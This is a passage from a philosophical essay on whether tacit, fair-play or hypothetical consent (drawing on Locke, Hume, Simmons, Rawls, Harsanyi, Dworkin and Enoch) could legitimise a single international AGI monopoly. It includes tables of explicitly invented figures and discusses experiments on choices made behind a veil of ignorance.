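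The project could try to repair this with a notice telling every user that by logging in they accept its monopoly. Simmons might still object that people who log in to translate a manual don't intend to consent to anything, but other philosophers think he asks too much here. *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent*, an online note, recounts Raz's counterexample of a park with a notice that everyone who enters must keep certain rules. Visitors usually come to enjoy themselves, not to take on obligations. For Raz, it is enough that a person believes that her act will change what others may or must do, that it will do so because she acts with that belief, and that onlookers will understand this. Puryear (2019), in *Consent by Residence*, gives a similar example of a port terminal in Barbados, where a sign warned that entering counted as consent to a search. He went in to reach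 the streets of Bridgetown and didn't want to be searched, but he could not have complained if officers had searched him.

Raz and Puryear are probably right about intention, so a clear notice could turn the use of a product into consent. But that consent would be limited in scope. A city could not bind visitors to obey the parks department for life by adding a line to the sign, and a login page could hardly bind users to obey the project for life. The notice would also work less well as AI became more useful. Once most employers required AI, people who refused to log in could lose their livelihoods, so Simmons's fifth condition would fail for the same users whose numbers seemed to show broad support.

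### Taking a share of the benefits

Forethought's plan gives countries in good standing a share of the project's profits. If Chile automatically deposited some of that money in Marta's bank account, she might not even notice, and she would have done nothing that could be called agreeing.

Alaska, by contrast, pays its oil dividend, a share of the state fund's earnings, only to residents who apply each year. The project could also require an application, on a form that states plainly that applicants accept the monopoly. If people had a deadline and could decline by not applying, this arrangement would meet the first four conditions, and a completed form would be close to express consent.

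Whether it met the fifth would depend on how much people needed the money. A few hundred dollars a year would be easy enough to give up. But if the project automated nearly all work, as Forethought thinks it might, the dividend could be many people's only income. Simmons (1998) says in the encyclopedia entry *Forms and conditions* that consent doesn't bind when someone extracts it by coercion, exploitation or an unfair bargaining advantage. A project that had taken over most paid work and then made money for food conditional on acceptance would have such an advantage. The project's forms would be better evidence of consent in the early years, when the sums were small.

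Marta can't refuse some benefits. If the project prevents a pandemic or stops a careless rival, she is safer whatever she thinks of it, so her benefiting from it doesn't show whether she agrees.

### Not protesting

The directors in Simmons's example kept quiet after the chairman had asked for objections, but AI companies have not asked the public for objections. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026), a hostile commentary on Anthropic's chief executive, describes how Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans help update the constitution for the company's model, Claude. The exercise was much like Meta's forum on chatbots, and not taking part in such an exercise does not express a view on whether anyone should build AGI.

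Supporters of a single project can't claim that the public has been silent, either. In late 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence. Surveys have also found much opposition. Ansari was objecting to the race between companies, though, and might think differently of a project run by governments.

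Most people have said nothing in public about AGI. Some are content, while others are busy, think protest is useless, or live under governments that punish it. An observer can't tell these people apart by their silence. Hume imagined a usurper who drives out the lawful king and keeps such strict discipline in his garrisons that for ten or twelve years nobody raises a murmur against him, though the people hate him. Hume thought it absurd to say that they had consented because they were quiet. A project with the surveillance powers of an advanced AI could suppress dissent more thoroughly than any garrison, and if it had also shaped what people wanted, even sincere contentment would be doubtful evidence of consent.

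Hume did not count willing acceptance as consent either. In the English revolution of 1688, he noted, a majority of seven hundred men changed the succession to the throne for nearly ten million people. He didn't doubt that most of the ten million accepted the change gladly, but nobody had left the choice to them, and the new government punished those who refused to submit. Similarly, if most people turned out to be happy with an AGI monopoly, their happiness would be good and might help justify the project on other grounds, but they would not have authorized it.

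On a more modest view of silence, which Davis (2017) attributes to Locke in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, tacit consent works like a legal presumption. It is reasonable to assume that a person has consented until there is evidence that he hasn't. This is sensible for a club deciding whether to send members a newsletter, but if the project relied on the same presumption, Marta could defeat it by writing a letter to refuse. If her letter made no difference to what the project could require of her, the presumption would not be about her consent.

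### Staying in a country that joined

Suppose Chile joins the project, and Marta keeps her job and her house there. A supporter says that by staying she has accepted her government's decision. She knows from the news that Chile joined, but no official has told her that staying would count as acceptance. She has lived there all her life, so there is no clear deadline for objecting. She could object only by emigrating, and leaving her parents, her profession and possibly her language is a lot to require of someone who disagrees with one treaty. Simmons thinks that silence at a board meeting would not show consent if objecting meant resigning and losing all company benefits, and Marta would be giving up more than that.

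The Australian philosopher Harry Beran defended the view that residence is consent. According to Puryear, Beran argued in 1977 that educated adults know three things: that someone who stays in a state on coming of age accepts full membership in it, that people who freely join a rule-governed association have a duty to obey its rules, and that a state is such an association. They should therefore realize that by staying they take on a duty to obey. If they don't, their ignorance is negligent and doesn't cancel their consent.

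Simmons replied that ordinary people don't behave as if their eighteenth birthday were a turning point of this kind, so it seems ridiculous to call them negligent. Puryear concedes that many people may not know the first of Beran's claims, but he thinks they ought to, because everybody understands that a tourist in France submits to French law by going there, and it is a small step from this to thinking that a French woman submits to it by staying.

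Staying in a country may count as tacit acceptance of familiar laws, such as traffic rules and taxes, which both a tourist and a citizen turning eighteen expect. But someone who came of age in 1990 had no reason to think that staying would one day mean accepting one organization's control over AGI. If membership in a state means accepting whatever its government later signs, it commits citizens to far more than a tourist would think she had accepted by entering the country.

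Beran also thought that a state must give people real ways out to rule by consent. He started with the right to emigrate. *The Consent Theory of Political Obligation* (1987) also defends a right for groups to secede and a "dissenters' territory" for people who don't want to belong to any state. These requirements make his theory more demanding than Locke's. A state that locked its borders could not appeal to it, and Beran didn't claim that every existing state already meets its requirements.

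### Nowhere to go

In the early years of Forethought's plan, a person could escape the project's rules by emigrating, but not its risks. A German who disliked the treaty could move to Brazil, if Brazil had not joined and would admit her. She would still be exposed to the project's mistakes, since an AI that escaped from a data center in Texas would be as dangerous in São Paulo as in Berlin.

If a ban on rival AGI projects covered the whole world, nobody could escape the project's orders by moving. Critics of the residence theory already complain that people who leave one state ordinarily enter another that makes much the same basic demands. But states differ in their taxes, drug laws and press freedom, so migrants have some choice. A worldwide AGI monopoly would apply one rule everywhere, on one organization's orders. Locke thought a dissatisfied landowner who had consented only tacitly could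 give up his land and start again somewhere "free and unpossessed", but no such place would remain. Hume compared a resident too poor to leave to a man carried aboard a ship asleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea. Under a worldwide monopoly, even people with the means to emigrate would be in that position.

Puryear offers the best reply to this, which is that staying can be voluntary even if there is no way out. In an example he borrows from Locke's writing on free will, a man wakes in a locked room with a friend he has longed to see. He can't leave, but he stays willingly because he is delighted to be there. Puryear suggests that most people in liberal democracies likewise live where they do because they like it. He guesses that fewer than one in ten Americans would rather be elsewhere and can't go, and he accepts that such people don't consent by residing. The proportion may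 be higher worldwide. Gallup has found that about one adult in six would like to move permanently to another country, though most would not.

Even if choosing to stay in a country shows consent to its government, staying on Earth doesn't show consent to a single AGI project, although almost everyone wants to stay. Suppose the person who locked the man in the room announces that anyone who remains inside accepts him as master. The man gladly stays, but this doesn't show what he thinks of his new master, because he would be in the room whether he accepted the offer or despised it. In Barbados, by contrast, Puryear's walking into the terminal was evidence of his consent because he could have gone back to his ship.

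Puryear says explicitly that to consent, residents need only want to remain, even if they don't welcome the state's authority. In a country with open borders, staying still has some connection to accepting the government, since people who can't bear it can leave. Under a worldwide monopoly no one can leave, so that connection disappears. A woman who campaigned against the project every day of her life would still count as consenting to it if she kept living on Earth and enjoyed her life there.

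He also quotes a concession from Simmons that points the other way, that a person can freely agree to something when she has no alternative. But Simmons denied that her agreement binds her if she gives it only because she has no alternative, especially when others have removed the alternatives to make her agree. The project's founders would remove the alternatives on purpose, though perhaps for safety and not to extract anyone's agreement. Either way, they could not then claim that people chose the project because they did not choose something else.

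### Secession and opting out

If individuals can't leave, perhaps groups could, as Beran proposed. States have generally resisted this. Locke remarked that commonwealths don't allow anyone to dismember their territory, so a son who wants his father's land has to accept the government that comes with it. But a new worldwide body could let any region leave if it voted to.

A region that left completely could build its own AGI and end the project's monopoly. The founders could hardly permit that if they believed a second project would endanger everyone. They could, however, make a real concession by offering a partial exit, a territory where the ban on building AGI applied but the project gave no other orders. If people could move there without undue hardship and live decently, those who stayed elsewhere, understanding what staying meant, would give some sign that they accepted the project's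 wider rule. Their staying would not show that they accepted the ban or the risk, because moving would not free them from either. The arrangement would last only as long as the project respected it. Secession by majority vote would also require a way out for the minority, since if 60% of Patagonia voted to go, the other 40% would need to be able to leave Patagonia.

Opting out of services would suit individuals better. Since 1965 the United States has let the Amish and some other religious groups stay out of Social Security, the public pension system. They give up its benefits and don't pay its tax. The project could similarly let people refuse its products, its dividend and any decisions its systems make about them, such as whether to grant a loan. Refusing could be as simple as ticking a box, and people might lose little by it if schools, banks and hospitals had to keep serving them.

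People who left the opt-out box empty after a clear notice would then have consented to the services. But a person who opted out would still be subject to the project's ban and exposed to its risks, just as an Amish farmer who leaves Social Security is still subject to the criminal law. Her neighbors' use of AI might also change her life, for example by closing the shop where she worked.

### Fair play

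Supporters of a single project may feel that consent doesn't explain their objection to people who take the benefits and reject the rules. Someone who enjoys a world safe from rogue AI and then starts building one at home seems to be cheating, even if he never agreed to the rules.

Simmons thinks Locke confused signs of consent with acts that only "imply" consent. An act is a sign of consent when, under local conventions, it expresses an intention to agree. An act that implies consent may instead show that a person would have agreed if asked. It may commit him to agreeing if he is to be consistent, as when he tells his friends they would be idiots to refuse. Or it may bind him as though he had agreed. For example, a woman who joins a baseball game never consents to the umpire's decisions, but it would be wrong of her to play on and ignore them. Simmons suggests that Locke's highway traveler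 is like her, and that what binds them both has to do with taking advantage of an established scheme.

The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart and later John Rawls developed this into a principle of fair play. When people restrict their own freedom for a common enterprise, those who benefit owe it to them to accept similar restrictions. The principle can bind even someone who openly refuses to agree. For example, a man who rides the bus every day without a ticket still owes the fare, even if he says he never consented to it.

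In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argues that giving people benefits they didn't request can't put them in debt. He imagines that some of your neighbors find a public address system and post a list that assigns each adult a day to entertain the others with music, news and stories. You sometimes open your window to listen and enjoy it, and after 138 days your turn comes. Nozick thinks you have no duty to give up your day, which you might much prefer to spend otherwise. Otherwise, he argues, someone could throw books into your house and you would owe them payment.

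One reply is that fair play binds only people who accept benefits, as the bus passenger does, not those who merely receive them. This answers Nozick, but it also exempts most of the world, since people like Marta receive protection from a rogue AI whether they want it or not. The political theorist George Klosko argues instead that some benefits, such as national defense but not entertainment over a loudspeaker, are so important that we can presume everyone wants them. In his view, if such a benefit outweighs the burdens of providing it and the scheme shares those burdens fairly, people owe their part even though they could not have avoided the benefit.

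Protection from an AI catastrophe would qualify if anything does, provided the project supplied it and did not just replace one danger with another. Fair play may well give people a reason to respect a ban on building AGI, and Klosko's version answers the man in the garage better than any theory of tacit consent does. But the man would owe restraint, because that is what others have contributed. He would not owe the project obedience on other matters, just as the baseball player does not have to let the umpire choose her job.

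The project also fits the principle less well than a general moratorium would, because under a moratorium every country holds back and can fairly ask the same of the rest. Under Forethought's plan, Ghana and Argentina would hold back while the nine founders built AGI, kept most of the votes and took most of the profits. If Chile owed anyone restraint in return, it would owe it to Ghana and Argentina rather than to the founders.

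## What people would choose behind a veil of ignorance

A supporter who cannot show that Marta agreed to the project may say that she would have agreed if she had considered it impartially. The supporter expects an inspector in Chile to dislike a project that other countries run, and an engineer in California who owns shares in it to like it. The supporter would therefore judge whether the project is fair by asking what each woman would choose if she did not know which of the two she was. The best-known version of this question is in the philosopher John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

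### The original position

Rawls imagines a meeting, the "original position", at which people settle the basic rules of their society once and for all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, each acts as a trustee for one citizen, getting the best terms she can for that person and conceding nothing out of kindness to the others. The trustees compare theories of justice two at a time, from a list drawn from the history of philosophy, and must agree unanimously on one. They don't bargain or draft rules of their own.

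The trustees choose behind a "veil of ignorance". Rawls, in *Justice as Fairness*, calls the situation "purely hypothetical" and says that nobody in it knows his class, his talents, his intelligence or even what he wants from life. The trustees also don't know anyone's race, sex or religion, or how rich their society is. They do know general facts about economics, psychology and biology, and that almost everyone needs certain things whatever their plans, such as rights, opportunities, income and grounds for self-respect.

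People behind a veil of ignorance can't exploit their advantages because they don't know what those advantages are. In Locke's social contract, people know who they are, and Rawls thought this was why the contract could lead to a state in which only men with enough property voted. People with little to bargain with would accept those terms rather than go without a government. Treaty negotiations over AGI would resemble Locke's contract in this respect, since each government would know how much the project needed its participation.

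### Playing safe or playing the odds

Rawls thought the trustees should compare the worst position under each option and pick the option whose worst position is best, a rule known as maximin. It means choosing as if an enemy were going to decide who you will be. The economist John Harsanyi, who had described a similar choice in the 1950s, thought this irrational. He argued that if you have no reason to think you are more likely to be one person than another, you should assume an equal chance of being each, and that you then do best by choosing the society with the highest average welfare.

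Suppose that in one society nine people in ten have lives worth 100 and the tenth has a life worth 10, while in another everyone has a life worth 80. The averages are 91 and 80, so Harsanyi would choose the first society. Rawls would choose the second, because its worst position is worth 80 instead of 10.

Rawls admitted that maximin is usually bad advice. If one lottery ticket pays either nothing or $100, and another pays either one cent or $1, a person who followed maximin would take the second because its worst outcome is one cent better. Rawls thought the rule made sense only when people can hardly judge the probabilities, the safe option guarantees a life they can accept, and the other options could leave them with a life they can't accept. He later put little weight on the condition about probabilities. He cared more that the choice was final and that people should not gamble with some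 things. In his view, someone who would risk her freedom of religion for a chance of a higher income does not understand what it means to have religious convictions. Even someone who loves gambling should choose the safe option, because otherwise she might end up in a society that forbids it.

A choice about AGI has some of these features. Nobody can calculate the odds with much confidence, and a mistake may be permanent. But probably no option is safe in Rawls's sense, because even waiting carries some risk that somebody will build a dangerous system in secret.

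Rawls's trustees also have to choose in good faith, which means they may agree only to terms they expect to support willingly, wherever they end up. A trustee considering an AGI monopoly would have to ask whether she could willingly support it, rather than just put up with it, if she turned out to have no influence over its board.

### A device for choosing principles

Rawls used the original position to choose principles of justice for a society's main institutions. He argued that people behind the veil of ignorance would first choose equal basic liberties, including equal political rights. They would then choose fair equality of opportunity, and would allow economic inequalities only if these benefited the worst-off as much as possible. Because basic liberties come first, extra income cannot make up for the loss of one. An AGI project that made people rich but governed them without giving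 them a say would violate these principles.

A supporter of a single project can reply that Rawls relaxed the priority of liberty where conditions make it impossible to sustain, and that a race toward extinction would be such a condition. This reply is serious, but the supporter must also show that no freer arrangement would avert the danger.

Rawls also ruled out principles that contain proper names, or descriptions rigged to pick out particular people. His trustees therefore could not discuss a rule that gave the United States 52% of the votes. A rule that entrusted AGI to whoever was best able to build it safely would be open to discussion, but if only one country fitted that description, critics might well object that it was rigged.

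To apply the veil of ignorance to the project itself, we have to let the choosers know what AI can do and which options are available, but not who they are. This is closer to Harsanyi's version, in which the chooser knows everyone's circumstances and desires but not which person she will be. Rawls objected to such a thin veil because people's desires may result from injustice. For example, laws that gave equal weight to everyone's preferences in a segregated society would give weight to racial prejudice.

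### Why Rawls rejected a world state

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls set up another original position for international relations, in which trustees represent whole peoples. The trustees don't know the size of their people's territory or population, or their people's relative strength. Rawls argued that they would choose fairly traditional principles: peoples are free and independent, keep their treaties, respect human rights and do not intervene in one another's affairs except in grave cases.

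They would not choose a world government. Rawls thought it would either be a global despotism or rule a fragile empire, with frequent civil strife as regions and peoples tried to win their freedom. He was following the German philosopher Immanuel Kant, who argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows. Kant expected a power that absorbed all the others to become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy.

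But Kant also thought that reason favored a world republic. He settled for a league of free states partly because states would not give up their independence. He too used an imagined contract, as a test of laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a law passes if everyone could have consented to it. A world republic might pass that test even if no government would ever join it.

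Advanced AI would weaken one of Kant's reasons against a world government. A government whose AI systems could watch every district and staff every office might keep control of distant regions. But it would avoid civil strife largely because nobody could rebel successfully. AI therefore makes Rawls's fragile empire less likely and his global despotism more likely, or at least longer-lasting.

Supporters may answer that a project to build AGI is not a world state. Rawls expected peoples to set up organizations for trade and lending, and a confederation somewhat like the United Nations. A project that limited itself to safety and answered to its members could perhaps be another such organization. Rawls's objection to a world state would apply once the project acquired the powers that Forethought describes.

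Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge argued that Rawls put the wrong parties behind the international veil. They wanted one original position for all the world's individuals, because being born in Chile or California is as much a matter of luck as being born rich or poor. Their version is better suited to a claim about everyone's agreement, since it represents Marta herself and not only Chile.

### A worked example

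The following figures are invented and only illustrate the reasoning. Suppose you have an equal chance of becoming any person in the world. Nine percent of people are insiders, who live in the nine founding states, and the rest are outsiders. The values measure how well a person's life goes, where 0 is a catastrophe that kills everyone.

| Option | Risk of catastrophe | Insiders otherwise | Outsiders otherwise | Average after allowing for risk |
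|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single project | 5% | 100 | 40 | 43.1 |
| Several developers | p | 80 | 60 | 61.8 × (1 − p) |
| Negotiated delay | 2% | 50 | 45 | 44.5 |

The average for the single project is 9% of 100 plus 91% of 40, or 45.4. Multiplying this by the 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe gives 43.1. The risk from several developers is left as a variable, p, because people disagree about it so much.

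Suppose at first that delay is impossible. Having several developers gives an average of 55.6 if p is 10%, well above the project's average, but only 37.1 if p is 40%, which is below it. The two are equal at about 30%. Without the veil, outsiders would be harder to persuade. They would get 38 from the project, and they would get less than that from several developers only if p is above about 37%. Insiders would prefer the project even if rivalry carried no risk, since they would get 95 from it and at most 80 from several developers. Their support would therefore not be evidence about safety.

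Varying p while always leaving the project's risk at 5% would be a mistake. Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence, would expect a monopoly to be about as dangerous as rivalry. Someone who thinks the main danger is that rivals will cut corners has more reason to think a single project would be safer. The comparison depends on how much of the risk comes from rivalry, which can't be inferred from a high estimate of the total risk.

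Maximin is hard to apply to these three options because they share the same worst outcome, a catastrophe worth 0. A cautious chooser could instead compare the prospects of the worst-placed group, the outsiders, or pick the option that makes catastrophe least likely. Both rules are in the spirit of Rawls's caution, but if p is 20%, the first favors several developers over the project and the second favors the project.

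| Rule | If delay is impossible, the project wins when | If delay is possible, the winner is |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average | p is above about 30% | Several developers up to about 28%, then delay |
| Best prospects for outsiders | p is above about 37% | Several developers up to 26.5%, then delay |
| Lowest chance of catastrophe | p is above 5% | Several developers up to 2%, then delay |

Delay beats the project under every rule. But a supporter who left delay off the ballot, offering only the project and several developers, could get a majority for the project from people who would all have preferred to wait. Opponents could also skew the vote by adding a delay that would collapse as soon as one government cheated. Whoever writes the ballot has to show that each option is feasible and carries roughly the stated risk.

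The result for the average is also very close. The project would beat delay on average if it were worth 42 to outsiders instead of 40, or if its risk were below about 1.9%. In either case, p would still need to be high enough for the project to beat several developers. Both 40 and 42 are guesses, so a verdict that depends on the difference between them is unreliable.

The example also leaves out people who are not yet born. Rawls wanted his trustees to take later generations into account. If the veil hid when people would live as well as where, delay would look better, because waiting twenty years for new medicines would matter little to someone born a century from now. But a sick person alive today could die during the wait, and she would have a strong complaint if the trustees forgot that they might be representing her.

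### Figures that favor the project

A supporter could fairly object that the figures are based on the assumptions that outsiders would do better under rivalry than under the project and that a delay would hold. The supporter might instead assume that rival developers are very dangerous, governments would probably cheat on a delay, and the project has firmly committed to sharing its benefits.

| Option | Risk of catastrophe | Insiders otherwise | Outsiders otherwise | Average after allowing for risk | Outsiders' prospects |
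|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single project | 5% | 70 | 60 | 57.9 | 57.0 |
| Several developers | 30% | 80 | 60 | 43.3 | 42.0 |
| Negotiated delay | 10% | 50 | 45 | 40.9 | 40.5 |

The project now has the highest average, the best prospects for outsiders and the lowest chance of catastrophe, so Harsanyi's rule and both cautious rules favor it. Insiders would choose it too, since they would get 66.5 under the project and 56 under several developers. The veil is unnecessary here because everyone would do best under the project. If the world were like this, Marta would have a good reason to want the project, and a critic who still objected that it was a monopoly would have to explain why to her.

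The new figures may not be realistic, because they depend heavily on benefit sharing. Under the old figures, dividing the project's value equally would give everyone 45.4 points, or 43.1 after allowing for risk, and outsiders would still do slightly better under delay. In the new table, each insider gives up 30 points and each outsider gains 20. There are about ten outsiders for every insider, so each point that insiders give up has to produce nearly seven for outsiders. That is possible, since a dollar usually does much more for a poor person than for a rich one, but it would require sharing on a scale that rich countries have never attempted.

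The board must also keep its promise to share after the project succeeds. Suppose it might stop sharing once nobody can make it continue, leaving outsiders with 20. Outsiders would still do better on average than under the original delay, with its 2% risk, as long as the chance of that was below about one in three. Harsanyi might accept that gamble, but Rawls would object that people could lose all power over their rulers, the kind of loss he thought nobody should risk for a higher income. Forethought's draft treaty would let the founders amend the promise without asking the outsiders who relied on it.

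### What people choose in experiments

Rawls and Harsanyi both worked out from their armchairs what people would choose. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, put the question to students, in 98 experiments at universities in Canada, the United States and Poland. They recruited students in groups of five and explained four rules for distributing income:

- make the lowest income as high as possible, which is close to Rawls's view;
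- make the average income as high as possible, as Harsanyi's argument suggests;
- make the average as high as possible while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, or floor;
- make the average as high as possible while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes.

In the basic version, students first had to pass a test on the rules. They then practiced by choosing among income distributions and drawing slips from a bag that assigned them an income class. They received $1 in cash for every $10,000 of imaginary yearly income. The group then discussed the rules, for about 25 minutes on average, and tried to agree unanimously on one by secret ballot. The experimenters applied the chosen rule and assigned each student an income at random.

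Groups agreed surprisingly easily. Where the rules required unanimity, only seven groups failed to agree, all of them in Warsaw, where the organizers had mistakenly asked for a vote after five minutes. Of the 81 groups that made a choice, only one chose to maximize the lowest income, ten chose to maximize the average, and roughly three in four chose to maximize the average while guaranteeing a minimum income, or floor. They wanted to protect people from destitution and still let them get ahead. At the North American universities, the average floor was between about $10,300 and $11,300, a little above the $10,000 that the researchers treated as the poverty line. In Warsaw it was nearly $20,000.

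The result held when Frohlich and Oppenheimer changed the experiment. They lowered the lowest incomes, had some students divide losses from a $40 credit, and gave others instructions that didn't mention justice. An earlier report on the same research, Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey's *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (1987), found that cautious students did not favor Rawls's rule more than others did; students who were more willing to take risks liked it slightly better. Wolf and Lenger's *Choosing Inequality* (2013) also found that people in an experimental democracy accepted stark inequality as long as there was a strong income floor.

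The students' favorite rule gives an odd result when applied to AGI. Suppose people in the first worked example demanded a floor of 45 for outsiders if catastrophe was avoided. The rule would exclude the project, which would offer outsiders only 40. If delay were impossible, people would then have to choose several developers, even at a 90% risk of extinction. The rule suited a choice in which the worst outcome was a low income, but it provides no way to weigh a fair share against the chance of survival.

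### Choosing a rule for an AI assistant

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested the veil on a choice about an AI assistant. They recruited 2,508 people online for five studies, the first limited to UK residents. Each participant joined a group of four that gathered trees for a small bonus, with help from the assistant. Some members had dense fields and others had sparse ones. The participant decided whether the assistant should help the worst-off members or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping members who already had the best fields. Some participants knew which field they had when they decided, while others chose behind the veil, without knowing.

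Participants behind the veil were more likely to help the worst-off than participants who knew their position. Their odds of doing so were 2.6 times as high in the second study (890 people) and 2.2 times as high in the third (891 people), which let people play the game on screen. They also mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choices. In the first study, whether participants mentioned fairness accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitude to risk accounted for 6.5%. This counts against the idea that people behind a veil help the worst-off only to protect themselves.

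The veil's effect also depended on how the rules were presented. In the fifth study, the researchers labeled the rules "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed only charts of the results, and the veil no longer had a clear effect. Participants in all five studies chose between just two rules. Weidinger and colleagues suggest also testing mixed rules. This is sensible because a mixed rule won easily when Frohlich and Oppenheimer offered one. The options offered can therefore change which rule wins in real experiments as well as in a table of invented figures.

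People behind a veil of ignorance also don't always favor the worst-off. In 2019 Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman found that people who imagined having an equal chance of being anyone involved became more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. Decisions about AGI affect both people's shares of the benefits and their lives, so we can't confidently predict from these studies what people behind a veil would want.

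### From the laboratory to the project

None of these people chose an AGI monopoly, or even considered one. The students agreed to receive a few dollars according to a rule, and the online participants chose how an AI assistant would gather trees in a game. Neither group gave anyone power over their lives afterwards. The assistant could not kill anybody or refuse to hand over the trees, and no participant could decide to do without it.

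The participants also spoke only for themselves. In four of the tree-gathering studies, they believed they were choosing a rule for three other people, though the others were bots. Real people would have had to live with a rule that a stranger had picked. To test whether having a say made a difference, Frohlich and Oppenheimer gave some groups of students no choice and imposed the rule that earlier groups had favored most often. Those students might well have chosen the same rule, but they had no say in it. If a government imposed the project on Chile because volunteers in Maryland had favored it behind a veil, Marta would be in the same position, with much more at stake.

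A better experiment could recruit people from many countries, most of them outside the founding states, and ask them to choose among a monopoly, several regulated developers and a delay. It could give them the range of expert estimates and include some chance that the board would break its promises. If most chose the monopoly, its supporters would have evidence that it appeals to people thinking impartially. That evidence would not settle whether an imagined choice can bind people who never made it.

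The experiment should also ask people again once they know who they are. In the second tree-gathering study, some participants chose behind the veil to help the worst-off and then benefited from that choice. The researchers then gave them a better field, where the same rule would no longer help them, and asked which rule they would pick for another round. Sixty-six percent kept their original choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their position from the start. The other third of the veil group changed their minds even though only an imaginary bonus was at stake.

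## Whether an agreement nobody made can bind anyone

Suppose researchers ran that experiment, and people from every continent, choosing without knowing who they would be, picked the monopoly over both regulated developers and delay. Suppose Marta would have picked it too. A supporter could then truthfully tell her that she would have agreed to the project under fair conditions. But she never agreed, and she may wonder what the project can now demand of her that it couldn't before.

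### The bill for the weeding

Ronald Dworkin answered in a 1975 essay on Rawls that an imagined agreement adds nothing to such a demand. *Hypothetical Consent and Justification* (Stark, 2000) quotes his remark that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", rather than just a pale version of a real one. Dworkin accepted that he might have agreed to any number of rules if someone had asked him in advance. His reasons for agreeing might also be reasons why it is fair to enforce the rules against him. Unlike a real agreement, the fact that he would have agreed is not a further reason.

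Stark gives the example of a man who weeds her garden. If she promised him $25, he may insist on the money. If he weeds it unasked and then says that she would have agreed to $25, he may not insist on it, even if he is right. A project that billed Chile for protection from rogue AI because Chileans would have agreed to pay would likewise have no right to insist on the money, however good the protection was.

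The example is a little unfair to supporters, because the man could have rung the doorbell. A surgeon cannot ask an unconscious patient, and most people think it matters what the patient would have said. So either Dworkin overstated his point or something other than the imagined consent justifies the surgery.

### If the reasons do the work

The philosopher David Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, sets out the case for the second possibility in five steps, which he calls the transitivity argument. Applied to the project, it goes like this:

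1. The project may rule Marta because she would have agreed to it.
2. She would have agreed because of certain facts, such as that the project makes catastrophe less likely.
3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second holds because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
4. So the project may rule Marta because it makes catastrophe less likely.
5. So her imagined agreement does no work in justifying the project.

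The first step is the supporter's own claim. The second is hard to deny, because theorists imagine people as informed and impartial so that they will respond to the right reasons. If Marta would have agreed for no reason, her hypothetical agreement would not matter.

The third step can fail if "because" changes meaning during the argument. A patient might have agreed to a transfusion out of blind obedience to doctors, which would explain her agreement without being a good reason to treat her. But a supporter who says that any rational person would accept the project is claiming there are good reasons to accept it, so he cannot use this objection to the third step.

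Enoch accepts the argument up to the fourth step but rejects the move to the fifth. He compares real consent to solubility. Any of several physical structures can make a substance dissolve in water. If a biologist wants to explain what the substance does in a cell, the best explanation may be just that it dissolves, since any of those structures would have had the same effect. A fact can therefore depend on deeper facts and still matter in its own right. Likewise, a patient's signature permits the surgeon to operate whether she signed because she feared death or because she wanted to finish a philosophy paper.

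Defenders of hypothetical consent therefore have to show that it would count whatever the person's reasons were. Enoch thinks this is plausible for what an unconscious patient would have said had she been conscious. It is much less plausible for what a citizen would have said had he been rational, because asking that may just be another way of asking what reasons he has.

The choice behind the veil of ignorance looks like the citizen's case. In the worked example, the winner depended on the risks and payoffs in the table and the rule for comparing them, since the chooser had no tastes or convictions of her own. Anyone who disputes the result has to challenge the figures or the rule, because asking the chooser again would not settle the matter. Her choice may still be useful evidence, since imagining it can expose a proposal that appeals only to insiders. But the project's justification, if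 it has one, is its safety and fairness.

### Two patients and a salt cellar

Enoch accepts that hypothetical consent sometimes matters. In his example, two unconscious patients both need a blood transfusion to survive. One would have agreed to it. The other is a Christian Scientist with a deep religious commitment to refusing transfusions. Survival would be equally good for both, but giving blood to the second patient is more troubling, so the difference must have something to do with what each would have said.

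A third patient would also have refused, but only because he is terrified of needles. Enoch thinks the doctors may treat him once he is unconscious. The man probably regards his fear as a nuisance and would be glad to lose it, whereas the Christian Scientist's faith is part of who she is. She stands to lose what Enoch calls non-alienation, which means being treated in line with one's deep commitments. Imagined consent can serve this value because asking what someone would have agreed to is a way to find out what she deeply cares about.

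The veil of ignorance, however, hides those commitments. Someone behind it doesn't know what she wants from life, so she can't tell whether the project fits her commitments. To appeal to non-alienation, a supporter would have to look at actual people without the veil, and their commitments differ. A doctor who has spent her career fighting malaria might find that the project serves everything she cares about, but a monk who believes that only God should create minds would not. A board that writes its own rules may offend Marta, who has spent twenty years making sure that no fleet sets its own catch limits.

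In Enoch's other example, he asks his daughter for the salt, and she won't pass it because she is concerned for his health. A bland dinner doesn't threaten his deep commitments, but he can still object that what goes on his food is for him to decide. Enoch calls this concern sovereignty (here, personal sovereignty, to distinguish it from the sovereignty of states). His daughter can't justify her refusal by appealing to hypothetical consent, because once he has decided that he wants salt, it doesn't matter what he would have decided under other conditions.

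Enoch thinks that in politics people care about both values, but especially about personal sovereignty. He imagines a dictatorship that governs in line with everyone's deep commitments but gives them no say. Its fit with their commitments would count in its favor, but it would still be a dictatorship. He concludes that attempts to base legitimate political authority on hypothetical consent are "hopeless".

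A supporter can object that the salt is a misleading comparison. Enoch's dinner is his own business, but whether the world has one AGI project or five isn't Marta's alone to decide, since giving her the final say would deny it to eight billion others. I think this objection is correct, and it means Marta can't veto the project by appealing to her personal sovereignty, as she could veto a transfusion.

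But it doesn't help the argument from imagined consent. Some of what the project wants may be Marta's to give, such as a promise to obey its later orders, and only her actual decision can give it. The rest is a shared matter, and she is entitled to a fair share in deciding it. Working out what she would have said behind a veil of ignorance doesn't give her that share.

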